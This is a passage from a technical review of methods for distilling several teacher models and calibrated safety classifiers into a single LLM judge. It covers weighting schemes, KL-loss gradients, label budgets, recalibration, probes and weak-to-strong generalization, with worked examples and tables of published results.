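Suppose the averages over the sample are 7 for the code teacher and 3 for the mathematics teacher. Their scores on the mathematics prompts become 0.90 and 1.36. With only these two teachers and γ = 2, the mathematics teacher gets 69% of the weight, although it had moved less in absolute terms.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter student and specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following. They ran each form of training five times. They used two training sets, one with prompts that each needed a single skill and one that also had prompts combining two skills. The table gives the average score over the three skills.

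| Method | Single-skill prompts | Single- and two-skill prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 24.89 | 24.89 |
| Equal weights | 27.95 | 27.65 |
| Random weights | 27.72 | 27.96 |
| TrustMOPD | 30.04 | 30.41 |
| Routing by correct labels | 30.18 | Not tested |
| The right specialist for each test | 30.52 | 30.52 |

With single-skill prompts, TrustMOPD closed 91.5% of the gap between the untrained student and the specialists, and with the mixed set it closed 98.0%. The best method that used neither labels nor a reliability score closed about 54% with each. Equal weights probably do badly because two of the three teachers add little on any given case. If those two predict the same as the starting model, the geometric mean keeps only a third of the change in log-odds that the specialist learned.

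For the dosage answer, the weights could favour the code specialist where the critique traces the units, and the safety specialist where it discusses the harm to the child. But the score measures how much training changed a teacher, not whether the teacher is right. Reinforcement learning that made a specialist overconfident about its verdicts would also greatly change its probabilities for the verdict token, and so give it more weight on that token. Sun and colleagues call the rescaled scores "calibrated", but this means only that they are comparable between teachers. The scores are not probabilities, and the method never compares them with outcomes.

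The method also takes more compute than routing, because every teacher and the starting model must score every token. It can't use a small classifier as a teacher, because the classifier doesn't share the other teachers' starting model.

### Using a teacher only where it is right

When reference answers are available, a program can check each teacher. In the method of He and colleagues, every specialist first answers each question on its own, and a program compares its answer with the reference. If the student later gets the question wrong, only the specialists that got it right may comment on its attempt. A slowly updated copy of the student then reads their comments, along with one of the student's correct attempts if there is one. This copy acts as the teacher and supplies the token probabilities. The specialists influence the student only through text, so they need not share its vocabulary.

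With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student, this training raised average accuracy over the three subjects by 4.64 points. Accuracy in the student's weakest subject rose by 14.79 points, and the gap between its best and worst subjects shrank from 20.96 points to 5.30. However, the test had only 79 questions per subject. Neither this method nor the alternatives helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy was already similar across subjects.

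The check covers a teacher's answer but not the comment it writes afterwards. This is a bigger weakness for a judge than for a science student, because a judge has only two possible verdicts. A teacher that guesses passes the check half the time and may then justify a correct guess with an invented fault.

The filter could also damage calibration. Suppose the student cannot distinguish between ten answers, eight of which are unsafe, and a calibrated teacher gives each a 0.8 probability of being unsafe. The teacher's verdict is "unsafe" every time, so it passes the check on the eight unsafe answers and fails on the two safe ones. If no other teacher classifies those two correctly, the student trains on eight "unsafe" verdicts and no "safe" ones. If it learns from the verdicts, it will give "unsafe" a probability near 1 instead of 0.8. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities would have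 to keep the cases that the teachers got wrong, and could train the verdict on the reference labels, which this method already requires.

### A fault that the average loss hides

Combining teachers can bias a student's decisions even when each teacher is right about its own cases. Shen, Chen and Mao (July 2026) distilled two teachers into a 9-billion-parameter assistant in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*. One teacher specialised in calling tools, such as a program that looks up an order, and the other in replying directly. Each training case went to the appropriate teacher. The student learned to call tools too often. It made a call in 14.2% of the cases where it should have replied directly, compared with 4.9% for a model trained on both kinds of example without distillation.

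The cause was a shortcut to reduce the amount of data: at each position, a teacher returned scores for only its 32 most likely tokens, and the loss ignored all others. For the teacher that replied directly, those 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability, but they included the special token that starts a tool call on only 2 of 500 prompts. On the other 498, the loss didn't correct the student when it gave that token too much probability. The tool teacher ranked the token first on all its prompts and always pushed its probability up.

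The problem wasn't visible in the loss, whose average per token was about the same for both teachers, with a ratio between 0.95 and 1.03. The problem concerned one token that decides the rest of the reply, and a single token has too little effect on a sum over thousands to be noticed.

Shen and colleagues confirmed the explanation by adding the missing token back into the loss and retraining.

| Training | Unnecessary calls | Necessary calls made |
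|---|---|---|
| Top 32 tokens only | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Tool-call token added at the first position | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Tool-call token added at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| The student's top 32 tokens added | 7.4% | 87.0% |

Correcting only the first position barely helped, because the student began with ordinary words and made the call a little later. Correcting every position worked but also suppressed many necessary calls. Adding the tokens to which the student gave the highest probability was a better compromise, though each training step took 16% longer. A control instead added an unrelated token to which the teacher gave a similar probability, and unnecessary calls fell only to 13.3%.

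In a judge, the verdict is the equivalent of the tool-call token. Suppose the safety specialist handles mostly dangerous answers and the code specialist mostly harmless ones. The safety specialist raises the probability of "unsafe" on its own cases, while the code specialist gives the word almost no probability. "Unsafe" may then be missing from the code specialist's top 32 tokens, in which case nothing corrects the student when it calls a harmless script unsafe. The judge would flag too much harmless code, but its average loss would still look healthy because nearly all of its tokens belong to the critique. Correcting only the verdict might not be enough, since the judge could start describing harmless code as unsafe in the critique instead, just as the tool calls moved to later positions.

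Some versions of the training signal are less exposed to this problem. Su and colleagues' teachers score whichever token the student wrote, even if they give it a very low probability. The *Micius-Flash* version, which Liang and colleagues also use, penalises the student for giving too much total probability to tokens outside the top 32. Whichever version they use, developers can check a judge for this problem by measuring false alarms and missed faults separately in each domain.

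### How many labels a combination rule needs

Fitting any rule for combining probabilities requires labels, and more complex rules require more of them. The evidence comes from panels of judges, in which a program combines their verdicts into one probability without training a student.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared two kinds of rule for a panel of up to seven judges. The simple kind gives each judge a weight, or just averages the verdicts, and then recalibrates the result. The other is a table with an entry for every pattern of verdicts, such as "the first three judges say A and the rest say B". A table can represent any interaction between judges, such as a code judge's complaint that matters only when the safety judge also objects. But seven judges with two possible verdicts each produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and each needs its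 own labelled cases. With K judges, M patterns and n labels, the errors from having too few labels scale roughly as

$$\text{weights: }\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{table: }\frac{M\ln M}{n}$$

up to constants. For 128 patterns, M ln M is about 620, so a full table needs many hundreds of labels before it becomes reliable.

On four public benchmarks, with 20 to 800 labels for fitting, the simple rules had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and 11 of those differences were statistically significant. More labels helped on some benchmarks more than others. On RewardBench, the simple rules' Brier score improved only from 0.024 with 50 labels to 0.023 with 800. On LLMBar, a harder test of whether judges recognise answers that follow instructions, it improved from 0.229 with 20 labels to 0.186 with 300.

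Tables performed best on artificial data that Zhu and colleagues built so that the right answer depended on a six-way interaction between judges. With 16 labels, 77% of the test cases had a pattern that was missing from the table's training data. With 512 labels, no test case did, and the table's error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061. The real benchmarks showed little sign of such interactions.

These counts cover only the labels for fitting the rule. On RewardBench, the experiments used another 300 labels to order the judges and 300 to choose between rules. Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing a moderate budget in the ratio 1:2:1 between ordering the judges, fitting the rules and choosing one. A developer with 400 labels would use 200 for fitting, which is enough for a few weights but not for a large table.

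Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, reports that about 30 labels are enough, and that keeping every judge and recalibrating works better than keeping only the most accurate few. The theoretical argument is sound. With ideal calibration, adding a judge can't make the best possible combination worse. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the combining rule can reverse its verdicts.

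The measurements are harder to trust. On JudgeBench, recalibrating the panel's combined score raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, but recalibration only adjusts a single number per case and can't supply information that the judges lacked. The most likely explanation is that the correct label was nearly always the same in the data, in which case a rule could be accurate without using the judges' scores. The figure of 30 labels also applies to only one recalibration method, which has three parameters. Li found no similar improvement with 30 labels using Platt or temperature scaling. A few hundred labels for each question is a safer estimate.

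### Teachers with a different origin

Most research on multi-teacher distillation assumes that the teachers started from the student's own model. Liang and colleagues note that in most public studies the teachers are also specialists that have stayed close to that model, because each comes from a single round of reinforcement learning. Such specialists are comparatively easy to combine, and even averaging their parameters or training on their stored answers recovers most of what they learned.

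They tested six specialists that had drifted further, through large-scale supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Ordinary multi-teacher distillation recovered 30.0% of the specialists' average gain, the best earlier method 79.8%, and their procedure 97.0%. Their procedure starts from the average of the student's and all the specialists' parameters, which makes the student's likely tokens more similar to each teacher's. It trains mainly on cases that the specialist gets right and the original student gets wrong, and it uses a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to preserve existing skills. The absolute differences are small, because the specialists were on average only 3.57 points better than the student. Ordinary distillation gained 1.07 points and the full procedure 3.47.

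Even these specialists share the student's architecture, vocabulary and starting point. A 210-million-parameter safety classifier shares none of them, so a developer can't average its parameters with the student's, measure how far it has moved from a common model or compare its likely next tokens with the student's. The developer has to combine the classifiers' probabilities before distillation instead.

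## Whether calibration survives distillation

Suppose a single calibrated safety classifier is distilled into a judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", and the judge is able to match the classifier. As explained earlier, minimizing either forward or reverse KL then makes the judge's probability of "unsafe", p, always equal the classifier's probability, q. The judge therefore assigns 0.7 to the same responses as the classifier does, and 70% of them are unsafe. Calibration carries over completely as long as the judge is given the kind of cases on which the classifier is calibrated.

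A judge that nearly matches the classifier also stays close to its probabilities. If L is the average KL loss on the verdict, in either direction, then by Pinsker's inequality

$$\text{average of }|p-q|\;\le\;\sqrt{L/2}$$

A loss of 0.005 therefore keeps the average gap within 0.05. Developers have to measure this loss on new cases and only on the verdict, because averaging over a critique of thousands of tokens would hide the verdict's loss.

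Demir's experiment with Jev came close to this ideal case, and the student ended up better calibrated than its teacher. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports similar results for image classifiers. Students of a strong, well-calibrated teacher matched its accuracy and calibration, and the student of an overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher. But those students trained on blends of two images, which by itself reduces overconfidence. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that distillation may not pass on calibration, because a student can rank the labels as its teacher does and still give them the wrong probabilities.

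### How strongly each loss corrects overconfidence

Forward and reverse KL have the same best solution but, as an earlier example showed, reverse KL corrects a nearly certain judge much more weakly. A short derivation shows why. Let s be the judge's log-odds for "unsafe", so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and dp/ds = p(1 − p). For forward KL, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\left[-\frac{q}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]p(1-p)=p-q$$

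and for reverse KL,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

Suppose the classifier assigns an answer a 0.70 probability of being unsafe and the judge assigns it 0.99. The forward KL gradient is 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. The reverse KL gradient is 0.0099 × (4.60 − 0.85), or about 0.037, because the factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the judge is nearly certain. The table shows how the difference grows.

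| Judge's probability (classifier: 0.70) | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.037 |
| 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

If training changes only s, in small steps proportional to the gradient, reverse KL takes about 2.8 times as many steps as forward KL to lower the judge's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80. From 0.999, it takes about 9.5 times as many. Judges already trained with reinforcement learning on correct verdicts may well start this close to certainty.

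The correction is also uneven when the teacher scores only the token the judge wrote, as in RM-OPD. The gradient is 0.0035 when the judge writes "unsafe" and 3.4 when it writes "safe", which happens once in a hundred times. These rare "safe" verdicts supply about 91% of the average correction. With eight critiques per case, there is a 92% chance that none of them ends in "safe", and training then barely corrects the judge's overconfidence.

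Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, found the same weakness across whole texts. About 72% of the tokens their student wrote had a probability above 0.9, but these tokens supplied only 2.4% of the gradient. They replaced the usual loss with one that treats each token as a yes/no question, namely whether the model writes this token or any other:

$$\text{loss}=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

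Here p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token the student wrote. The gradient is p − q, as for forward KL, so the correction in the example above is 0.29 whichever verdict the judge writes.

This change raised the confident tokens' share of the gradient to 46.5%. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 44.4% to 51.8% for one student-teacher pair, and by 1 to 2 points for three others. Cao and colleagues also had students answer each problem in one test eight times, and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The new loss gave a lower ECE and higher accuracy than the usual one. That is encouraging, but agreement between answers is a different measure from the probability of a single verdict.

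Reverse KL also removes some of the teacher's uncertainty from the text itself. Jin and colleagues found that positions where the model spread its probability widely over several tokens (an entropy of at least 1) made up 18.5% of the teacher's text but only 6.8% of the student's. The proposed remedy adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. A developer would have to lower that threshold for a judge, because the entropy of a two-way verdict is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

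### A teacher that has seen the answer

So far, the teacher and the judge have had the same information. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce studied distillation from a teacher that has more information than the student. In the methods they tested, both are the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes extra help, such as a worked solution. The student sees only the question, and writes its reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence such as 0.85. Because the teacher has the answer, it favours a confidence close to 1, and distillation trains the student to state that confidence too.

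They prove three propositions about this mismatch:

1. If the extra help carries information about whether an answer is right, no rule based on the question alone can reproduce the teacher's probability of success. The closest such rule, measured by squared error, gives the student's own success rate.
2. The extra help makes the teacher's text more predictable on average. Matching the teacher therefore pushes the student towards more certainty than the question justifies.
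3. Developers choose help that works, such as correct solutions. The teacher succeeds more often than the student, so its success rate is too high a target for the student's confidence.

The third proposition is the most damaging for stated confidence. A teacher that is right 95% of the time with the solution in its prompt can be perfectly calibrated when it states 95% confidence, but a student that copies this number and is right half the time is badly overconfident.

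Calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), the remedy described earlier, trains the student to state its own measured success rate. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on science questions with one of the two distillation methods tested.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.897 | 31.0% | 0.587 | 0.559 |
| Ordinary distillation | 0.972 | 49.1% | 0.486 | 0.477 |
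| CaOPD | 0.382 | 50.0% | 0.266 | 0.281 |

These figures only partly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse. Mean confidence rose by 7.5 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 18.1, so the gap between them shrank from 58.7 points to 48.1. In all eight of their comparisons, across two models, two tasks and two distillation methods, mean confidence rose but the gap shrank. The models were already very overconfident, and most of that overconfidence remained after distillation.

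Distillation can do more harm to the differences between confidences. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B gave a correct response strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one in 39.6% of pairs on a test of tool use. After ordinary distillation, it did so in 8.5% of pairs, because it gave nearly every response the same confidence. The second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, instead improved on the same measure, from 35.1% to 50.3%.

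CaOPD nearly halved the ECE on science questions without reducing accuracy, but it overcorrected and made the model underconfident. The model's Brier score was still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 0.5 confidence. CaOPD worked better with the other distillation method, lowering the Brier score from 0.177 to 0.134 and leaving accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.3%. RLCR, the reward for calibrated confidence described earlier, reached nearly the same ECE but only 65.8% accuracy. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from the distillation method, which reached 80.6% without CaOPD.

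The improvement also partly carried over to a new subject. When the model was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry questions, its ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with ordinary distillation.

### When this problem affects a judge

The argument applies to a classifier such as BERT-as-a-Judge, which reads a reference answer, if the finished judge will have to work without one. It doesn't apply directly to a classifier that reads only what the judge reads, because that classifier has no information the judge lacks.

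Suppose ten dosage scripts look equally suspicious to the judge, and six are faulty. A classifier that can compare each script with a correct one gives the faulty scripts a 0.99 probability of being faulty and the others 0.01. The best single probability for the judge is 0.60. Forward KL averages the classifier's probabilities and gives 0.598, almost exactly right. Reverse KL averages the log-odds and gives 0.71. If the classifier is even more certain, with 0.999 and 0.001, reverse KL gives 0.80, although the judge's input is the same.

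To prevent this, the judge needs equal access to the case. As with the weaker student described earlier, it must also be able to make the distinctions that the classifier makes.

The written criteria in the RM-OPD teachers' prompts are less of a problem because they do not reveal the verdict. Hong and colleagues gave their teacher the human annotators' reasons, which often reveal the preferred answer, so that teacher is much more like the ones in the Salesforce experiments.

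Calibration also depends on what the judge's probability refers to. If it is the probability that an answer is unsafe, giving a calibrated teacher a reference answer raises the teacher's probability for unsafe answers and lowers it for safe ones, so the average still equals the true share of unsafe answers. But if it is the probability that the judge's own verdict is right, the teacher's confidence will be too high a target, because a teacher with the reference will be right more often than the judge.

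CaOPD could give such a judge a better target, but counting how many of the judge's verdicts are right requires the correct labels. A developer who has labels for every training case can train the verdict's probability on them directly, without a calibrated classifier.

### Recalibrating the finished judge

Developers can also correct an overconfident judge's probabilities after training. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on a judge as they do on a classifier, and they also work on confidence that the judge states in words.

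*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) compares these corrections on a 30-billion-parameter judge that gives the probability that people will prefer the first of two answers. The table shows the log loss on held-out pairs. A judge that always predicted 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69.

| Test set | Labelled pairs | Uncorrected | Temperature or Platt scaling | Group-wise correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
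| PKU | 73,900 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MTBench | 709 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

On three of the five sets, the judge's own probabilities were worse than always predicting 0.5. Temperature scaling fixed this with a single fitted number, and Platt scaling did equally well.

The group-wise correction in the last column deals with errors that cancel out overall. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to the first answer being preferred in each of 200 pairs, and people prefer it in 140 of them, so the judge looks calibrated. But people might prefer the first answer only 55 times in the 100 pairs where it is longer, and 85 times in the other 100. The judge then overrates long answers. Temperature and Platt scaling can't correct this, because they turn every 0.7 into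 the same new number.

CallM looks for such groups automatically. It fits a set of decision trees to the labels, using as inputs the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. The experiments measured bias towards an answer's position, its length and the model family that wrote it. In all 14 combinations of test set and bias, CallM left less error than temperature or Platt scaling.

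It also raised accuracy, from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench. Gains this large suggest that the trees do more than recalibrate. They learn which answers people prefer from as many as 59,000 labelled pairs, so they are in effect a new classifier with the judge's confidence as one input. On MTBench, where they had fewer than 600 pairs to learn from, the gain over temperature scaling was small.

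Simple corrections can also look better than they are. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the ECE of one model's confidence in its own answers from 0.568 to 0.008, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.302. As with the constant classifier described earlier, an ECE near zero does not show that the corrected confidences are useful. More flexible methods can overfit. For panels of judges, Li recommends beta calibration, a three-parameter curve with a penalty against overfitting, when there are enough labels, and Platt scaling otherwise. Methods that fit an arbitrary rising curve tended to memorise the labels when the scores took only a few distinct values.

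### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

A judge's internal activations may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to extract it, each a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of the judgment. They chose the weights that minimised the Brier score for predicting whether the verdict was right. The method leaves the judge unchanged and needs only one critique.

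They trained the probes on PPE and compared them with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten verdicts that agreed with the majority. The table shows the ECE for J1-Llama-70B, a judge trained by reinforcement learning.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
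| JudgeBench | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| RewardBench | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |

The probe did best on new examples from PPE and on JudgeBench, and worst on RewardBench. Four of the seven other judges also did better on JudgeBench than on RewardBench. Judges are right more often on RewardBench because it is easier, so the probes' cautious estimates were too low there. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution suits uses where a false alarm causes serious problems or a mistake is dangerous. But underconfidence also sends people many cases that the judge could have decided correctly by itself.

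The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labels, while the stated confidences were left uncorrected. A fairer test would use the same labels to fit Platt scaling to the stated confidences. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models answering questions, in which stated confidence was competitive with a linear probe once both had been fitted to labels.

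The probes were well calibrated, but they also could not reliably tell right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, they gave the right verdict higher confidence than the wrong one in 52% to 71% of pairs, depending on the judge; guessing would give 50%. Much of the improvement in ECE must therefore come from lowering confidence in general.

Probes require access to the judge's activations, and a developer may have to fit a new probe whenever the judge changes. But a probe can serve as the teacher in distillation, as in Xi and colleagues' experiments, and the trained model then works without the probe.

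### Matching scores to human ratings

Many judges give scores from 1 to 5 instead of probabilities. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, correct such scores by *quantile matching*. If F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are no higher than j, and F_H is the same for human ratings, the corrected score is

$$g(j)=F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr)$$

Suppose a judge gives a score of 3 to 20% of answers, 4 to 50% and 5 to 30%. People rate 20% of the same answers 2 or lower and 70% 3 or lower. The judge's 3 then becomes a 2, and its 4 becomes a 3. Its 5 stays a 5, even if people give that rating to only 10% of answers, because the method must convert equal scores to the same rating.

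Across four judges and five datasets, the method reduced the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53. With 200 labels, the error was only 5% to 6% above the lowest it reached with any amount of data. The correction did not change how well the judges ranked answers, and the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, which has different criteria for each question, so Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each criterion.

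Quantile matching adjusts the judge's scores so that each score occurs as often as it does in the human ratings. This is possible even if the judge gives the high scores to the wrong answers, so quantile matching does not produce calibrated probabilities. For a yes/no verdict, it could at most make the judge output "unsafe" as often as people do.

### Whether repair afterwards is enough

If a few hundred labels can correct a finished judge, developers could choose teachers for their accuracy and ignore their calibration. They have to check the finished judge anyway, because distillation can introduce errors that the teachers didn't have. Calibrating the teachers doesn't save labels, since each teacher needs its own labelled cases. A developer who can calibrate only once should therefore calibrate the judge.

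The counterargument is that recalibration can't restore distinctions the judge has lost. Suppose half the answers have a 0.60 chance of being unsafe and the other half 0.95. If an overconfident judge gives them 0.99 and 0.999, Platt scaling can recover both true probabilities by multiplying the log-odds by 1.10 and subtracting 4.64. If the judge gives every answer 0.99, the best correction changes every score to 0.775. The Brier score is then 0.174, compared with 0.144 for the true probabilities.

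A calibrated teacher makes the judge less likely to lose this distinction. A judge might give both groups of answers the teacher's probability for the first group. If the teacher gives the first group 0.60 and the second 0.95, the judge's forward KL loss on each answer in the second group is 0.33. If an overconfident teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.999, the loss is only 0.007, so training does far less to teach the distinction, even though both teachers rank the answers in the same order.

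Calibration is also harder to repair in a general judge than in a classifier. A single correction for all criteria can hide opposite errors, such as overconfidence about code and underconfidence about safety. Correcting fifty criteria separately, at 200 labels each, would take 10,000 labels, and a criterion an operator has just written has none. Teachers with calibrated probabilities might help the judge give sensible probabilities for new criteria, but Xi and colleagues saw calibration drop on unfamiliar questions, which suggests that this would only partly work.

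A direct test would distil the same classifier into two judges, one using its original probabilities and the other using its temperature-scaled probabilities. The developer would then recalibrate both judges on the same few hundred labels and compare their Brier scores on familiar and new criteria. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. If the scores were equal, the developer could calibrate the finished judge instead of the teachers, as the proposal currently does.

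## Whether the judge inherits its teachers' errors and holds up in use

A simple way to check a distilled judge is to measure how often it agrees with its teacher on cases held back from training. Suppose a safety classifier is right on 80% of these cases, and a judge distilled from it gives the same verdict on 95%. With two possible verdicts, exactly one of the models is right wherever they disagree, so the judge's accuracy is between 75% and 85%. If they agreed on every case, the judge would be right 80% of the time and make all of the classifier's mistakes.

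High agreement between the judge and the classifier can't rule out errors that both make, whether the judge copied them or both learned the same bias from their training data. It also doesn't show that the judge is accurate on cases missing from the sample, such as new kinds of harm or answers that another model learns to write because the judge overrates them.

To learn whether the judge is more accurate than the classifier, a developer needs true labels only for the 50 cases out of 1,000 where the two disagree. If the judge is right on 35 of them and the classifier on 15, the judge is two percentage points more accurate overall. Finding the errors they share requires labels for a sample of the other 950.

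### Copied errors

The proposal's classifiers are much smaller than the judge they teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation at OpenAI, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The title refers to a strong model doing better than the weaker model whose labels it learned from. They trained a small language model on true labels, had it label new cases, and trained a larger model on those labels. Their measure of success was the share of the accuracy gap that the student recovered:

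$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with true labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between 70% and 90%.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, which is the task closest to judging. These models are very old, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

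Whether a student copies an error depends on whether the error follows a pattern it can learn. Suppose a teacher gives the wrong label at random with probability ε. If the true chance that an answer is unsafe is r, the average label for such answers is

$$\tilde r=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

If a random fifth of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), clearly unsafe answers get an average label of 0.8 and clearly safe ones 0.2. A student with enough data learns these averages, so all its verdicts are still right. But its probabilities are much too close to 0.5, with an expected calibration error of 0.2, so the developer still has to recalibrate them on true labels.

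Systematic errors don't average out. If a classifier ignores units, it calls every script with the pounds error safe, and the student learns to do the same. Calibrating the classifier doesn't solve this. If 20% of dosage scripts are dangerous and the classifier can't tell which, it can give every one of them 0.2 and still be calibrated. The student then learns to give 0.2 even to a script whose fault it could have found by itself.

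Burns and colleagues used linear classifiers on science questions to compare errors the student can reproduce with random ones. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors and barely outperformed it. When the researchers flipped true labels at random until the labels were no more accurate than the teacher's, the student did much better than its labels. In a more extreme test, they put the teacher's answer in each of the student's prompts, and the student recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% normally. A developer should therefore keep the classifier's verdict out of the judge's prompt during training.

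More encouragingly, they also found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, and that students tended to learn the task before the teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. Finding that point requires true labels, so a small labelled set is useful even when all the training labels come from classifiers.

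Burns and colleagues also added a loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss suits the proposal less well because rewarding confidence works against calibration.

### What theory adds

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple kind of student, a linear model trained with squared error. Let f be the true probability and e the teacher's error. Each splits into a part the student can represent (∥) and a part it cannot (⊥). The mean squared errors are then

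$$\text{teacher: }\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2+\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: }\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2+\lVert f_\perp\rVert^2$$

The student copies all of the error it can represent and drops the rest. It also has an error of its own, f⊥, which would remain even with perfect labels. Two equally accurate sets of teachers can therefore produce students with different errors. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34 when the errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when they were not.

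Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors, although by this formula they could copy more, because they can represent more of them. The likely reason for the difference is that their students had already learned a good deal about the tasks and trained only briefly, while the formula describes a student that fits its labels as closely as it can.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The student inherits the teacher's error one for one in whatever it learns, and the teacher's blind spots cap the student's performance. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic result in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*. In another simple model, the student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data increases, even if the teacher's error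 doesn't shrink at all.

Calibration gets less attention in this literature. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's calibration error and concludes that the weak teacher must itself be well calibrated. This supports the proposal's second step, but the bounds don't show whether recalibrating the finished judge would work equally well.

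### Weak critics

Another way to limit copied errors is to have the weak teacher comment on the larger model's answers instead of labelling them, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). A comment such as "check the boundary cases" can help even if the teacher can't solve the problem, and the larger model can still reject bad advice.

The first test involved no training. A 14-billion-parameter model answered each problem, a 3.8-billion-parameter model wrote a critique, and the larger model revised its answer. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

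| Critique | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Written for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One harmful critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The harmful critiques came, where possible, from attempts where revision had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They cancelled the whole gain on science questions, but most of the gain on instructions remained, so much of that gain may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the effect of the critique from that of a second try.

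They then trained the larger model with on-policy distillation. The teacher and student were the same model, but only the teacher had the critique in its prompt. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7%. For science questions, they trained a different 4-billion-parameter model using critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six of ten rounds, but fell to 39.3% by the end.

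The training kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance. The method therefore depends on correct answers, which a developer lacks when the task is too hard for the supervisor. A judge poses a further problem because it chooses between only two verdicts and will often revise to the right one whatever the critique contains. The teacher would also have to be a small language model, since a classifier can't write critiques.

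### Bias towards related models

A judge may favour answers from models that learned from the same source as it did. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training text. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

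Their main experiment tested the closest relationship. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, so the three students differed only in whose answers they had learned from. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

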